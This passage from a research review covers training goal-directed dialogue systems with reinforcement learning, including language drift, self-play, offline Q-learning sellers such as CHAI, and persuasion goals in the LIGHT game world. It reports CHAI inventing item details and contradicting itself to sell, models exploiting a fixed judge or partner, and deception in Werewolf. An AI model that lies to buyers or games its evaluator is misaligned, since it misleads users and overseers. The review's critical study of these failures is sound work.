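When the networks were trained on reward alone, the English became strings such as "table table table", though the German often remained correct. In one version, the networks came to use "punk" for "child". "Punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 test captions that should have contained "child", and the second network translated it correctly as *Kind*.

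Most of the improvement in German didn't depend on drift, since the second network achieved three quarters of it while the English stayed fixed. Drift raised the German score by about 2 more points but lowered the English score by 15. Both languages scored better with the extra rewards than with the original reward alone, so these networks could succeed without losing normal English.

The reward for likely English favours fluent sentences, but a fluent sentence can have the wrong meaning. A network rewarded only for likely English left out details and added quotation marks, which were common in its reference texts. The reward for matching the picture uses a separate model to check whether the English fits the photograph that the caption describes. A booking conversation has no photograph, but a flight table might serve a similar purpose.

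Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, distinguish drift in grammar ("is cat?" for "is it a cat?"), in word meaning and in function, as when a system agrees to one deal and then carries out another. Their remedy uses repeated copying:

1. Copy the current model, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on reward for a short time.
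3. Have the teacher produce examples, and train the student to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
4. Start again with the improved student.

The short imitation stage passes on regular patterns, which are easy to learn, more reliably than the teacher's newest quirks. In a game where one network described an object and another identified its properties, this method led to higher task success and more correct use of words than training with reward alone or with a mixture of reward and imitation of the original data.

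Another solution is to keep the wording out of the training. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning*, Papangelis, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a restaurant-seeker and an information-provider at the same time. Each learned only which of 23 kinds of move to make, such as asking for a phone number. Separate networks, trained beforehand and then fixed, turned the moves into sentences. The wording therefore can't drift, but designers have to list the moves for each new task.

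With large language models, researchers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $p_0$ and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0),$$

where KL measures how far the two models' probabilities differ and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Tabacof and Joglekar used this penalty, yet the small seller that they trained with large updates still degenerated. It let fragments of the code that recorded its offers slip into 92% of its messages, and it began more than half of them with "I appreciate". By the KL measure, it had moved less than their largest seller, which passed all the checks that the researchers had set in advance. Distance from the starting model is thus a poor warning of drift.

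### One model in every role

In self-play, a model practises against copies of itself that keep learning too, so its partner improves as it does. But the two can also develop habits that work only between them. Liao and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 play 500 games per round, then trained the model to imitate the conversations that scored above average. After ten rounds, its average score against people had risen from 0.8 to 4.9, and it reached agreement with them in 76.5% of games, up from 13.3%.

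People could still understand the trained system, though its vocabulary shrank. Almost all of the gain in scores came from completing more games. Scores didn't rise with training among the games with people that ended in a deal. A version that Liao and colleagues rewarded for beating its opponent learned to reach agreements with itself but got no better against GPT-4.

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to groups. A single model speaks for every participant, with a different role description for each. In each round, all participants speak at once and then see what the others said. At the end, each participant receives a reward based on the outcome for its own role, and training uses these rewards to update the shared model.

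A single reward at the end of a long conversation gives little information about any particular word. The researchers therefore assign credit in two stages. After each turn, a second network estimates the eventual reward, and the turn gets credit based on how much better or worse the conversation goes from then on than estimated. If the expected reward rises from 5 to 7, that turn has probably helped. The method then treats the turn's credit as a reward and divides it among the turn's words.

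The first test used SOTOPIA, the collection of role-plays with private social goals. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and had GPT-5 score each character on seven criteria, including goal completion, believability and the effect on the relationship. In 100 conversations with the untrained model, the trained one scored moderately higher on the main criteria. It did much better on measures outside the reward, especially seeking compromise. For example, one character who wanted fried chicken promised a trip to a salad bar the next day.

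Jiang and colleagues present this as cooperation emerging from competing goals. But the reward contributed to the cooperation, because it scored good relationships as well as each character's own goal. GPT-5 also judged both the training and the test, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce what GPT-5 scores highly, as has happened with models trained on everyday conversation.

The second test was Werewolf, a game in which hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. The winning side gets a reward of 1 and the losing side 0, with a reduction for players eliminated early, so scoring doesn't require a judge. The trained model, based on Qwen-3-4B, won about 72% of games as the werewolves, up from 55%.

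Concealing one's identity is part of this game, so deception is expected. The researchers saw deception in 59% of werewolves who survived to the end and 35% of those voted out. These figures compare survivors with losers, not the model before and after training, so they don't show that training increased deception. Survivors also had more turns in which to deceive.

Language drift came back in a cruder form. The models repeated the game's instructions, mixed languages and wrote badly formatted messages. In Werewolf one side always wins, so even a conversation full of nonsense earns somebody a reward. Jiang and colleagues needed three safeguards:

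- They began with imitation of good conversations, including games played by human experts.
- GPT-5 checked every turn for naturalness, reasoning, format and signs of degeneration, and a turn that failed got no reward.
- They stopped training when too many turns failed the check or the model's choice of words became increasingly random.

Without these measures, training easily failed. The researchers suspect that small models are part of the problem and call for tests with larger ones. They report no conversations with people. In such conversations, Lewis and colleagues' best-trained negotiator lost most of its advantage.

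## How can a goal be learned from recorded conversations alone?

A system that practiced with people instead of a simulated partner would not learn to exploit the simulation's quirks. But Lewis and colleagues' negotiator needed thousands of practice negotiations, and people would have to deal with the mistakes a system makes while learning by trial and error. Verma and colleagues considered this impractical and used conversations that people had already held.

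Offline reinforcement learning trains a system using only stored conversations. It needs the same corpus of human conversations as imitation training, plus a score for the outcome of each conversation, such as the price a seller got. The scores show which conversations went well, but not which replies were responsible or what would have happened if someone had said something else.

### Combining two mediocre conversations

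Suppose the travel agency gives a clerk 10 points for booking the flight that suits the customer best and 4 points for booking a worse one, and deducts 5 points when the clerk pushes something the customer doesn't want. Its corpus contains two calls, both from customers who want the cheapest flight.

| Clerk's turn | Call A | Points | Call B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what matters most | 0 | Pushes a business-class seat | −5 |
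| 2 | Offers the cheapest flight, which has a connection | 0 | Offers the cheapest flight, which has a connection | 0 |
| 3 | Shrugs off a worry about missing the connection, so the customer books a dearer non-stop | 4 | Explains that the airline would rebook her for free, so she takes the cheapest flight | 10 |
| Total | | 4 | | 5 |

A clerk who asked, offered and then explained would score 10, but neither clerk did all three. A system that imitates both calls scores 4.5 on average. A system that imitates just the better call scores only 5, because it also learns to push business class.

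Offline reinforcement learning can find the better combination by estimating a value function, $Q(s,a)$. This is the total reward that a system can expect if it says $a$ in state $s$ and makes the best choices from then on. Training moves the estimate for each recorded reply towards the Bellman target,

$$Q_{\text{target}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward the reply earns at once, $s'$ is the conversation after the partner has answered, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards.

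With $\gamma = 1$, we can calculate the values by working backwards from turn 3, where explaining is worth 10 and shrugging is worth 4. Offering the cheapest flight at turn 2 is therefore worth 10 in both calls, even though the clerk in call A then shrugged. At turn 1, asking is worth $0 + 10 = 10$ and pushing business class is worth $-5 + 10 = 5$. A system that picks the highest-value action at each turn will ask, offer and explain, combining parts of the two calls in what researchers call stitching.

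A simpler method credits each reply with the points that followed it in the recording. It gets turn 3 right but turn 1 wrong, where asking led to 4 points and pushing led to 5.

Stitching assumes that the two calls are in the same situation from turn 2 onwards, although their states differ because the state includes everything said so far. The network that estimates $Q$ has to treat the two histories as alike, and it will make mistakes if a customer who has just had to refuse business class reacts to the same explanation differently from one who hasn't.

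### Values for sentences that nobody said

The maximum in the Bellman target covers every possible reply, but the corpus contains only a few. The network's estimate for a reply unlike any in the data is little more than a guess. Some guesses are too high and others too low, and the maximum selects the ones that are too high.

Suppose that 1,000 sentences absent from the recordings are each worth 5 points, and that the estimates of their value contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then be about 8.2 on average. This figure enters the target for the previous turn, so that turn's estimate becomes too high as well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the method, explains that ordinary reinforcement learning corrects such errors because the system tries the overrated action and gets a lower score than expected. A system that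 learns only from recordings cannot try the action, so it does not get this correction.

One remedy is to take the maximum over only those sentences that a person might plausibly say. A language model trained on the corpus can supply a handful of these candidates. With five candidates instead of 1,000, the same errors would produce a highest estimate of about 6.2. The errors should also be smaller, since the candidates resemble sentences in the data.

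### CHAI: five replies and five prices

Verma and colleagues' system, CHAI, uses this remedy to play the seller in the CraigslistBargain task. It works as follows:

1. The researchers trained GPT-2 medium, a small language model, to imitate the transcripts, with a placeholder instead of each price.
2. For every point in the recorded negotiations, this model wrote five possible replies.
3. A second, much smaller network learned $Q$ from the recordings and their rewards. Its Bellman target considered only the prepared replies, combined with prices between 70% and 100% of the previous offer.
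4. In a new negotiation, the language model writes five replies and a program draws five prices. The value network scores all 25 combinations.
5. The system draws one combination at random, with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$.

Always choosing the highest-scoring candidate made the seller's behaviour too uniform, so the choice is a random draw that favours higher scores. A sale at the full list price earns 10 points, so a candidate whose expected sale price is higher than its rival's by 10% of the list price is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to be chosen.

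The researchers tested CHAI and other sellers against five kinds of simulated buyer, with 200 negotiations for each pairing. The table gives averages over the buyers, with failed sales counted as zero revenue. As an additional safeguard, conservative Q-learning lowers the values of replies that are not in the data.

| Seller | Completed sales | Revenue as a share of list price |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI with conservative Q-learning | 88.7% | 0.67 |
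| CHAI without it | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| Older system with hand-designed moves (best version) | 80.4% | 0.66 |
| Lewis and colleagues' reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 0.28 |
| Language model alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |

The comparison with the language model matters most, because the same kind of model writes CHAI's candidate replies. Choosing among them by value tripled revenue. In one sample, a buyer proposed $3,000 a month for a flat, and the language model offered it for $2,200. In a similar conversation, CHAI said it couldn't go that low and got $3,300. The older system earned about as much as CHAI, but people had to define its moves for this task.

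In a smaller test, with 50 negotiations against one simulated buyer, the results depended heavily on the reward. When the researchers rewarded CHAI only for the sale price, its average asking price was 96% of the list price, and it sold in 34% of negotiations and earned 0.29. A version with a heavy penalty for rejected offers sold in 90% and earned 0.68. Rewarding revenue alone would have produced the most revenue if the value estimates had been accurate for this buyer, so they evidently overstated the value of asking for high prices.

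Sixteen people also bargained twice with each of CHAI, the language model, and a version of the older system. They rated CHAI's coherence at 3.9 out of 5 and its human-likeness at 3.5, compared with 2.7 and 2.5 for the language model. Training towards a goal made the system seem more human, at least to this small group. The study reports only ratings for these conversations, so the evidence that CHAI sells better comes from simulated buyers.

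### A seller with no reason to be truthful

One of the printed conversations concerns an iPhone 5S listed at $135. According to the advertisement, the phone is in great condition without scratches, and the owner has upgraded to an iPhone 7. When the human buyer asked questions, CHAI answered that the phone came with a charger, was a month old and had been bought new by the seller from an Apple store. None of this is in the advertisement. The buyer got the phone for $100.

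In another conversation, a buyer asked whether a wireless router was damaged, and CHAI answered that it had a small scratch. CHAI later called the router "new, in excellent condition", and when the buyer objected, it denied that the router was scratched.

The system probably learned to invent details by imitating the sellers in the corpus, who were paid online workers and had to make up details about goods they had never owned. The value network then chose among the candidate replies by expected reward, which did not depend on whether they were true. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that without further terms in the reward, "there is no reason for CHAI to be truthful". The assigned goal was to sell at a good price, but the buyer presumably wanted accurate information about the item too.

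### Steering one word at a time

Before training, CHAI needs a language model to write alternative replies for every recorded turn, which is slow. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) removes that step. Its method, ILQL, estimates a value for each token instead of each complete reply and trains only on tokens in the data.

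To avoid searching for a maximum among unrecorded replies, ILQL learns a second function, $V(s)$, which approximates the value of the best *recorded* choice in a state. Training minimises

$$\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[Q<V]\big|\,(Q-V)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[Q<V]$ is 1 if $Q$ is below $V$ and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ becomes the average of the recorded choices. At $\tau = 0.9$, an error counts nine times as much when $V$ is too low as when it is too high, so $V$ moves towards the best choice. In the travel agency's calls, the choices at turn 3 were worth 10 and 4. Their average is 7, but with $\tau = 0.9$ the result is 9.4. Using 9.4 in place of the maximum, asking at turn 1 is worth 9.4 and pushing business class 4.4, so the good combination still wins.

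When the system speaks, an imitation model $\pi_0$ proposes the next token and the values adjust its probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}.$$

Suppose the imitation model gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20%, but the second is worth half a point more. With $\beta = 4$, the second word's probability rises to 65%. The imitation model doesn't change, so it keeps the language close to the corpus.

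Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on a game in which the system asks questions about a hidden picture and loses a point for every turn until a program can narrow down which picture it is. ILQL scored −5.21 and plain imitation −5.25, so there was almost nothing to gain. They then used the same recordings but subtracted 2 points whenever the other speaker answered "yes" or "no". Imitation fell to −10.85, and imitating only the best recordings gave −7.48, while ILQL scored −5.57 because it had learned to ask questions that need fuller answers. A system can thus learn to pursue a goal that the recorded speakers never had, provided that some of them happened to say things that help achieve it. CHAI's method matched ILQL's score on this task but took more than twice as long per conversation and was more sensitive to its settings.

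Later tests were less favourable to stitching. *LMRL Gym* (2023) compared ILQL with the simpler method that credits each reply with the reward that followed it. Scores run from 0 to 100, with 50 for the average recording. In a maze with full information, ILQL scored 99.9 and the simpler method 75.0. ILQL did worse in two conversation tasks: it scored 75.0 against 88.0 at guessing somebody's home city, and 46.3 against 57.2 at selling cars. Merely imitating the most successful car sales scored 54.8. One likely reason is that the same position in a maze recurs often, while conversations rarely repeat exactly, so the network has less reliable grounds for joining them. These experiments used small models and simulated partners.

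### Letting a language model write the corpus

Offline reinforcement learning can only combine what the corpus contains. If no clerk ever asks an indecisive customer a narrower question, the method has no evidence that it helps. Collecting human conversations with enough variety is expensive, so Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, had GPT-3.5 write them:

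1. GPT-3.5 receives a description of the task and lists kinds of people the system might meet, with different budgets, interests and temperaments.
2. It writes conversations with these people, with instructions about whether the agent should succeed or fail.
3. It revises the conversations so that people reveal their preferences gradually, which gives the agent a reason to ask.
4. ILQL trains a small GPT-2 model on the results.

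Twelve people talked to this model and to GPT-3.5 itself, which had instructions to gather information before answering. In a travel-agent task, they rated the small model's questions at 4.0 out of 5 and GPT-3.5's at 2.9. With 50 simulated travellers, the small model's first recommendation was right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. By the end of the conversation, the gap had narrowed to 86% versus 82%. GPT-3.5 tended to send long lists of questions or suggestions, which is weak evidence of how today's models behave.

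To test whether reinforcement learning added anything to the imagined data, Hong and colleagues also trained models to imitate that data. The researchers then played difficult users, behaving in ways that the data lacked, and showed the conversations to the same twelve people. For the travel task, satisfaction was 3.4 with reinforcement learning and 1.9 with imitation, but the ratings for asking useful questions were almost equal, at 2.6 and 2.5. The advantage seems to come from recovering after a bad recommendation, but the researchers chose these situations because they expected imitation to struggle in them.

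GPT-3.5 wrote each conversation in this corpus to fit an outcome fixed in advance, so the scores reflect how GPT-3.5 portrays success, not how any customer reacted. A system trained on them can inherit GPT-3.5's errors about how people behave, just as a system that practises with a simulated partner can inherit that partner's errors.

### Learning what to ask from an expert's later questions

Many recordings have no score, but an expert's later questions can reveal what she needed to know. In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this idea to train a system that asks patients about their symptoms before recommending medicine. They trained it on 1,600 real conversations between pharmacists and patients and kept another 400 for testing.

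At each turn, a language model reads the rest of the recorded conversation and lists the relevant facts that the pharmacist went on to obtain. If anything is on the list, the right decision is to continue, and if the list is empty, the right decision is to stop. The learner writes a question and decides whether to continue. Apart from a term for format and length, its reward is

$$R = R_s\,(1 + \beta R_a).$$

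$R_s$ is 1 if the decision to continue or stop is right and 0 otherwise. $R_a$ is 1 for a question that targets a fact on the list, 0.5 for one that is only relevant and 0 for an irrelevant one. The formula multiplies the two, so even a good question scores 0 if the pharmacist already knew enough.

If the pharmacist asked about fever and then about allergies, imitation training favours asking about fever first, whereas this reward gives full credit for asking either question first. The method needs no Bellman target, because the recording shows what was still missing.

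| Qwen2.5-7B | Questions that hit a missing fact | Stopped when the facts were complete |
|---|---|---|
| With instructions only | 13% | 16% |
| Imitation | 8% | 74% |
| *Grounded in Reality* | 41% | 93% |

A model with 32 billion parameters improved less. Its share of precise questions rose from 13% to 37%, but it stopped correctly in 88% of cases, compared with 87% under imitation. These figures measure agreement with the pharmacists, as judged by the same kind of language model that supplied the reward. They do not measure whether patients got the right medicine.

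The researchers then put a 32-billion-parameter model, trained on more than 100 times as much data, into an online medication service with thousands of users a day. In a four-week live test, it obtained complete information in 93% of conversations, and 88% of its questions counted as good. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as past conversations in a parallel service staffed by people.

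Wei and colleagues call this performance "superior to human experts" in their abstract and "comparable" in their conclusion. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because the two services may have had different users and were used at different times. A purchase is also the pharmacy's goal, but a patient may be best served by advice to see a doctor.

The system also learns the pharmacists' habits. They usually finished within three to five turns, and a safety question they never asked can't appear on the list of missing facts. But unlike the clerks with their cards, the pharmacists had to ask for the information they needed, so their transcripts contain the behaviour the system has to learn.

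### What current systems use

Training for general chat often uses only part of each conversation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on open-ended questions in which the developers cut each recorded conversation down to the user's first message. A judge then compares the model's single reply with a fixed one, so the model gets no reward for asking a question that helps three turns later.

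Recorded conversations are also used to train simulated users. *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains a model to predict what people say to assistants, then adds reasoning and reinforcement learning, and finally lets agents practise on it. As is common with such data, the logs record what users say but generally not why they say it.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, still uses a value function, but in a simpler form. Companies often release a system, log its conversations, retrain it and release it again, and the study builds its method on this cycle. After each round, the method fits $Q$ to the outcomes that actually followed each reply, without a Bellman target, and uses $Q$ as the reward for ordinary single-reply training.

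Releasing the system repeatedly can make up for the lack of stitching. In the travel agency's case, the system would learn in the first round to explain the rebooking at turn 3, but it would still rate pushing business class above asking a question. As long as it sometimes asked, the next round's logs would include calls that open with a question and end in 10 points, which would reverse the ranking. The method did best on five of six simulated negotiation tasks. On CraigslistBargain, it raised a score that combines price and speed from 0.36 to 0.55, while a method closer to ILQL reached 0.45. However, it no longer learns from old recordings alone, because every round needs new conversations.

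Later work applies CHAI's approach, in which a small value network guides what a language model writes, to larger models. *Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) uses the network to estimate how likely a planned strategy is to lead to various outcomes. A large model then uses these estimates to revise its plan, without needing to be retrained. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a value network to choose a persuasion strategy at each turn for an operator who urges residents to flee a wildfire. With people playing the residents, the system succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations, compared with 42 for a language model without the value network. This difference is too small to show that the value network helped.

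## How is an agent given a goal in a shared game world?

Offline training needs recordings with an outcome to score, such as a sale price, and small talk has no such outcome. But if the speakers share a game world where they can act as well as talk, a program can check whether one of them picked up a sword or hugged the other. In 2020, Prabhumoye and colleagues used such checks to give small talk a goal. Their system had to talk another character in the text-based fantasy game LIGHT into performing a particular action.

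### A world written by online workers

Urbanek, Fan and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write almost everything in LIGHT, the game world introduced in *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*. The workers described 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,755 characters, and gave each character a persona of a few sentences. The gravedigger, for example, is lonely and would like to talk to someone who isn't dead.

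Characters can say anything, show one of 22 emotes, such as a smile or a sigh, and perform physical actions such as getting, giving, stealing, wearing, hitting and hugging. Physical actions have conditions. For example, a character can't drop a lantern he isn't carrying.

To collect conversations, the researchers put two workers at a time into a scene and assigned each a character. On each turn, a worker wrote one line and could add one action or emote. The workers played 10,777 episodes. The researchers told them to play their characters convincingly but gave them no goals, although some made up goals as they played. In one episode, a king tells a servant to polish his scepter and hands it over, and the servant puts it in a bucket. The king evidently wants a clean scepter, but the data doesn't label this as his goal.

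### Talking someone into an action

Prabhumoye and colleagues turned these recordings into tasks by picking an action that one character had performed and giving the other character the goal of getting them to do it. For example, a guard in an armory might have to get an archer to pick up a weapon. This supplied thousands of goals that nobody had to write, each possible and plausible in its scene.

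The system plays the guard. It sees the location, its own persona, the goal and the conversation so far, but not the archer's persona. It can only speak, so it can't hand the archer the weapon. It earns a reward of 1 if the archer performs exactly the required action within a set number of turns, either one or three, and 0 otherwise.

Every model in the experiment is a retrieval system that chooses its lines from about 111,000 that people wrote for LIGHT. To compare them, one network turns the situation into a list of numbers and another does the same for each line. The researchers used this design in four ways:

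1. **The partner** plays the archer. It learned from the recordings to choose both lines and actions as people did, and it never changes while the other models train.
2. **The imitation model told the goal** learned from every recorded action. Its training example was whatever the other character had said just before, with the action supplied as the goal.
3. **The topic model** first chooses one of 200 topics and then a line that fits both the topic and the situation. The researchers obtained the topics by automatically grouping similar situations. In a version with 50 topics, the groups included animal noises, asking the price, prayer and asking a favor.
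4. **The top-K model** takes the 200 lines that the second model considers most likely and learns which of them to say.

Reward trained only a small part of the last two models. In the topic model, with $\mathcal{O}$ for everything the system sees, the line is

$$u = T_u(\mathcal{O}, c), \qquad c = P(T_s(\mathcal{O})).$$

The large networks $T_s$, which reads the situation, and $T_u$, which picks the line, learned from human conversations and then stayed fixed. Only $P$, a two-layer network that chooses the topic $c$, learned from reward. The simpler version of the top-K model gives candidate line $i$ the probability

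$$\pi(u_i) = \frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}, \qquad t_i = (A\tilde{s} + b)^{\top} v_i,$$

where $\tilde{s}$ represents the situation and $v_i$ the line, and reward adjusts only $A$ and $b$. The main version replaces this formula with a small network that looks at all the candidates together.

Prabhumoye and colleagues train so little of the network because adjusting a whole large network by trial and error takes enormous amounts of practice and computing and risks language drift. Even the topic chooser took about two weeks to train on eight graphics processors for one-turn goals, and five weeks for three-turn goals.

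### What reward added

The table shows how often the partner performed the required physical action. Familiar settings are locations that appear in the training data, although the test episodes are new. New settings come from six kinds of location that the researchers held back from training, including an underwater city and a frozen tundra.

| How the system chose its lines | One turn, familiar | One turn, new | Three turns, familiar | Three turns, new |
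|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 18.3% | 16.1% | 34.9% | 34.4% |
| Imitation, no goal | 18.5% | 16.0% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Imitation, told the goal | 22.3% | 19.3% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| Topic chosen by reward | 35.9% | 31.3% | 56.1% | 49.6% |
| Top-K line chosen by reward | 40.2% | 33.1% | 53.7% | 44.9% |

A random line appears to succeed 18.3% of the time because the partner often performs the action anyway, having learned from recordings of characters doing similar things in similar places. The top-K model succeeds about 40% of the time in one turn, so its gain over a random line is about 22 percentage points.

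A model that imitated people without a goal did no better than random lines. Saying what a person would plausibly say in an armory, for example, had no more influence on whether the archer took a weapon. This shows the problem more clearly than the failed flight bookings do, because the imitation model here did not have to search a table.

Giving the imitation model the goal added only about 4 points, probably because its training examples show which words came before an action but not which words caused it. If the gravedigger says hello and a thief then picks up a shovel, the model learns to say "hello" when the goal is for a thief to pick up a shovel. For ten of the eleven kinds of action, the model's most common openings included the same greeting, "Why hello there, I haven't seen you in a while", with slight differences in spelling.

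After training on reward, the topic model favored "Have a taste of this" when the partner had to drink something and "Be gone you foul beast!" when the partner had to hit somebody. It favored the same line, "Here sir, I found this," for getting, giving and dropping. Its success rates over three turns show a similar pattern. The partner hugged in 85% of the episodes that called for it and hit in 64%, but got the right object in only 44% and put an object in the right place in 4%. Rare actions generally had low success rates.

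Emotes were harder to elicit. In familiar settings, random lines produced the required emote in one turn 9% of the time, compared with 17% for the top-K model and 25% for the topic model. The simpler version of the top-K model reached 22%, so the ranking of methods depends on the kind of goal.

The reward-trained models also learned some things that didn't carry over to new episodes. In one-turn tasks, the top-K model succeeded in 68% of its training episodes but only 40% of the familiar test episodes.

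### Three tries or a plan?

A system with three turns could use the earlier ones to set up its request, or it could just try three times. To find out which happened, the researchers let models trained on one-turn goals speak three times. In familiar settings, the topic model reached 49%, compared with 56% when trained on three-turn goals. The figures for the top-K model were 53% and 54%. In new settings, the top-K model trained on single turns was slightly ahead, at 47.5% versus 44.9%. The top-K model thus shows hardly any sign of having learned to plan, and the topic model shows a little.

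Goals that no single line could achieve are a better test. The researchers identified them by checking whether any topic or candidate line available to the model would achieve the goal immediately. Judging from the reported success rates, about a fifth of the test goals were of this kind. Given three turns, the topic model achieved 7% of them and the top-K model 5%, compared with 69% and 66% of the other goals.

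In one failed attempt, a cat had to get a challenger in a dungeon to drop some poison. The cat remarked that the poison smelled good, and the challenger gave it to the cat. A character can drop only what he is carrying, so the cat then needed to persuade the challenger to take the poison back. Instead, the cat made small talk, and the challenger dropped a bag of herbs.

### Steering a partner and serving one

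The success rates also include cases in which the agent did little to achieve its goal. In one, the agent played a frightened young soldier who had to get a guard to take off his shield. The guard complained that the shield was tiring him and hugged the soldier, who thanked him for the hug. The guard then asked the soldier to hold the shield and took it off, and the agent received a reward of 1.

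In another episode, a songbird told a wasp to get out, and the wasp hit her. This counted as a success because the songbird's assigned goal was to be hit, though nothing in her persona suggests that she wanted this. The goal came from the log of what the other character had done, so it may not match what either character would want.

The reward also did not depend on whether the partner benefited. The system would have earned the same point for getting an archer to take a weapon, which he might want, as for talking him into giving away his last coin. A system trained this way to talk to customers would act as a salesman rather than an assistant. To train an assistant, developers would have to make the customer's own wishes part of the reward.

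Many characters can share LIGHT's world, but each test involved only two. Both were models, and the partner was the same fixed model in training and testing. The researchers report no conversations with people. With people, the LIGHT models could lose much of their advantage, as Lewis and colleagues' negotiator did. For example, "Here sir, I found this" may prompt a model to pick something up but may not work on a person.

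### A dragon with motives of its own

*How to Motivate Your Dragon* (Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) replaced the borrowed goals with ones that suit the character. Online workers read a scene and a persona and wrote down what the character might want, at three levels. For example, a dragon wants to recover a stolen golden egg and punish the knight who took it, then return the egg to its hoard, and eventually own the largest hoard of any dragon. The workers also listed seven actions the character might take along the way, one of which became the goal. They wrote 7,486 of these quests.

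People then played the quests with a model as their partner, and the researchers kept 2,111 of the games. Each recording includes the player's written goal, which the original LIGHT episodes lack. In one game, the dragon grabs the egg, the knight protests that he would have handed it over if asked, and the dragon knocks him off a cliff.

The trained system could also act for itself, switching from speech to an action after every few lines. It earned 1 point if either character performed the goal action. It earned a separate reward for speech, based on a human demonstration with $n$ lines. Saying one of those lines earned $1/(2n)$, plus another $1/(2n)$ if a judging model called the Dungeon Master ranked the line among the most likely at that point. The "speech goals" in the results therefore measure how closely the system's speech matches that of human players, rather than how much it influences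 its partner.

| What the system could do | Action goals reached | Speech goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Act and speak | 42.0% | 33.0% |
| Act only | 46.9% | – |
| Speak only | 4.0% | 34.1% |
| Speak only, with no reward for speech | 6.7% | 9.5% |

Human players reached 60% of the action goals. The system did best when it could only act, and it rarely got what it needed by talking. Prabhumoye and colleagues' systems succeeded far more often with words alone, but they tried to elicit actions that the partner's character had already performed in a recorded scene. A dragon wanting its egg back doesn't give the knight a comparable reason to return it. The two experiments also differ in training and episode length, so we can't attribute the difference in success to the goals alone.

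Removing the reward for speech raised the persuasion success rate from 4.0% to 6.7%, while the speech score fell by more than two thirds. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that the lines that persuade the partner often don't sound natural. The effect is small but larger than the variation between runs. Since the partner was again a fixed model, some of the persuasive lines may have worked only because of that model's quirks.

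Reinforcement learning also beat imitation in this setting. The best system reached both kinds of goal in 30% of quests, compared with 15% for the same network trained only to imitate. But training on human play before reinforcement learning did not always help. A network with no earlier training reached 42% of action goals through reward alone, while one first trained on LIGHT's conversations and quests reached 12%. The best results came from training on general material first and then adding LIGHT, which kept action goals at 42% and raised speech goals from 12% to 33%.

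### Practicing rare goals

Most quests that workers wrote involve getting an object, or hitting or hugging someone. A system that trains on them gets little practice at anything else, which may explain some of the earlier failures on rare actions. In *Situated Dialogue Learning through Procedural Environment Generation*, Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl (2021) therefore had models generate new quests. The models start with a character and a suitable location, write a motivation and a goal action, and then add the objects and characters that the quest requires. If the goal is to hit a dragon, for instance, the world needs a dragon and preferably a sword. About 89% of the generated quests were achievable.

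Training began with the usual mix of quests and moved in stages to a mix in which every kind of goal was about equally common. This raised the share of 211 unseen quests in which the system reached both its action goal and its speech goal from 30% to 37%. Repeating the rare human-written quests more often raised the success rate to only 34%, so new quests helped more than extra practice on old ones. Training on quests assembled from randomly chosen characters, places and objects lowered the rate to 21%. These quests had the most variety but often made no sense, with deserts next to swamps. The researchers limited every world to two characters, although they expected the method to work with more.

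### Three characters and nothing to achieve

*Multi-Party Chat* (Wei, Shuster and colleagues, 2023) added a third speaker to LIGHT. Its dataset contains 10,917 conversations, each among three people who could send messages at any time. A model that joins such a group has to decide when to speak and keep track of who is who. As in the original game, the players had characters to portray but no goals.

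Predicting which of the three characters would speak next was difficult. Guessing gives 33% accuracy, and the best model reached 54%. It reached 85% when it was also given the next line and only had to identify the speaker. Another design gave each character its own model, which independently chose between a line and silence. This design reached at most 36.5%, because an error by any of the three models could make the prediction wrong.

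The researchers then had people chat with two characters played by models. These people marked 25.5% of messages as confusing one character with another when the model had trained on two-person conversations, and 2.2% when it had also trained on the new group conversations. With the added training, the average rating of the conversation rose from 2.5 to 3.8 out of 5. But choosing the next speaker with a trained model instead of at random brought no clear improvement.

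Wei and colleagues suspect this is because nobody had a goal. When three villagers are chatting about the weather, it hardly matters who speaks next, but if one of them has to warn the others before a thief leaves with the silver, speaking two turns late means failure. An experiment without goals can't show how much good timing matters. By then, researchers had used LIGHT to study goals between two characters and conversation among three, but not goals in three-way conversation, although its multi-user world seemed well suited to that.

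In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) point out another limitation: the characters in the group recordings are equals, while an assistant in a group has to judge whether its contribution is needed. They had language models write 16,000 conversations in which two to six people talk and an AI assistant occasionally steps in, usually without being asked. Models trained to imitate the assistant's choices stayed silent in half the cases that called for a contribution. Reinforcement learning that penalized missed contributions more than interruptions cut this to about a fifth. However, the goal was to speak when the assistant in the generated conversations had spoken, and the reward did not depend on whether the group got anything done.

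### Goals on both sides

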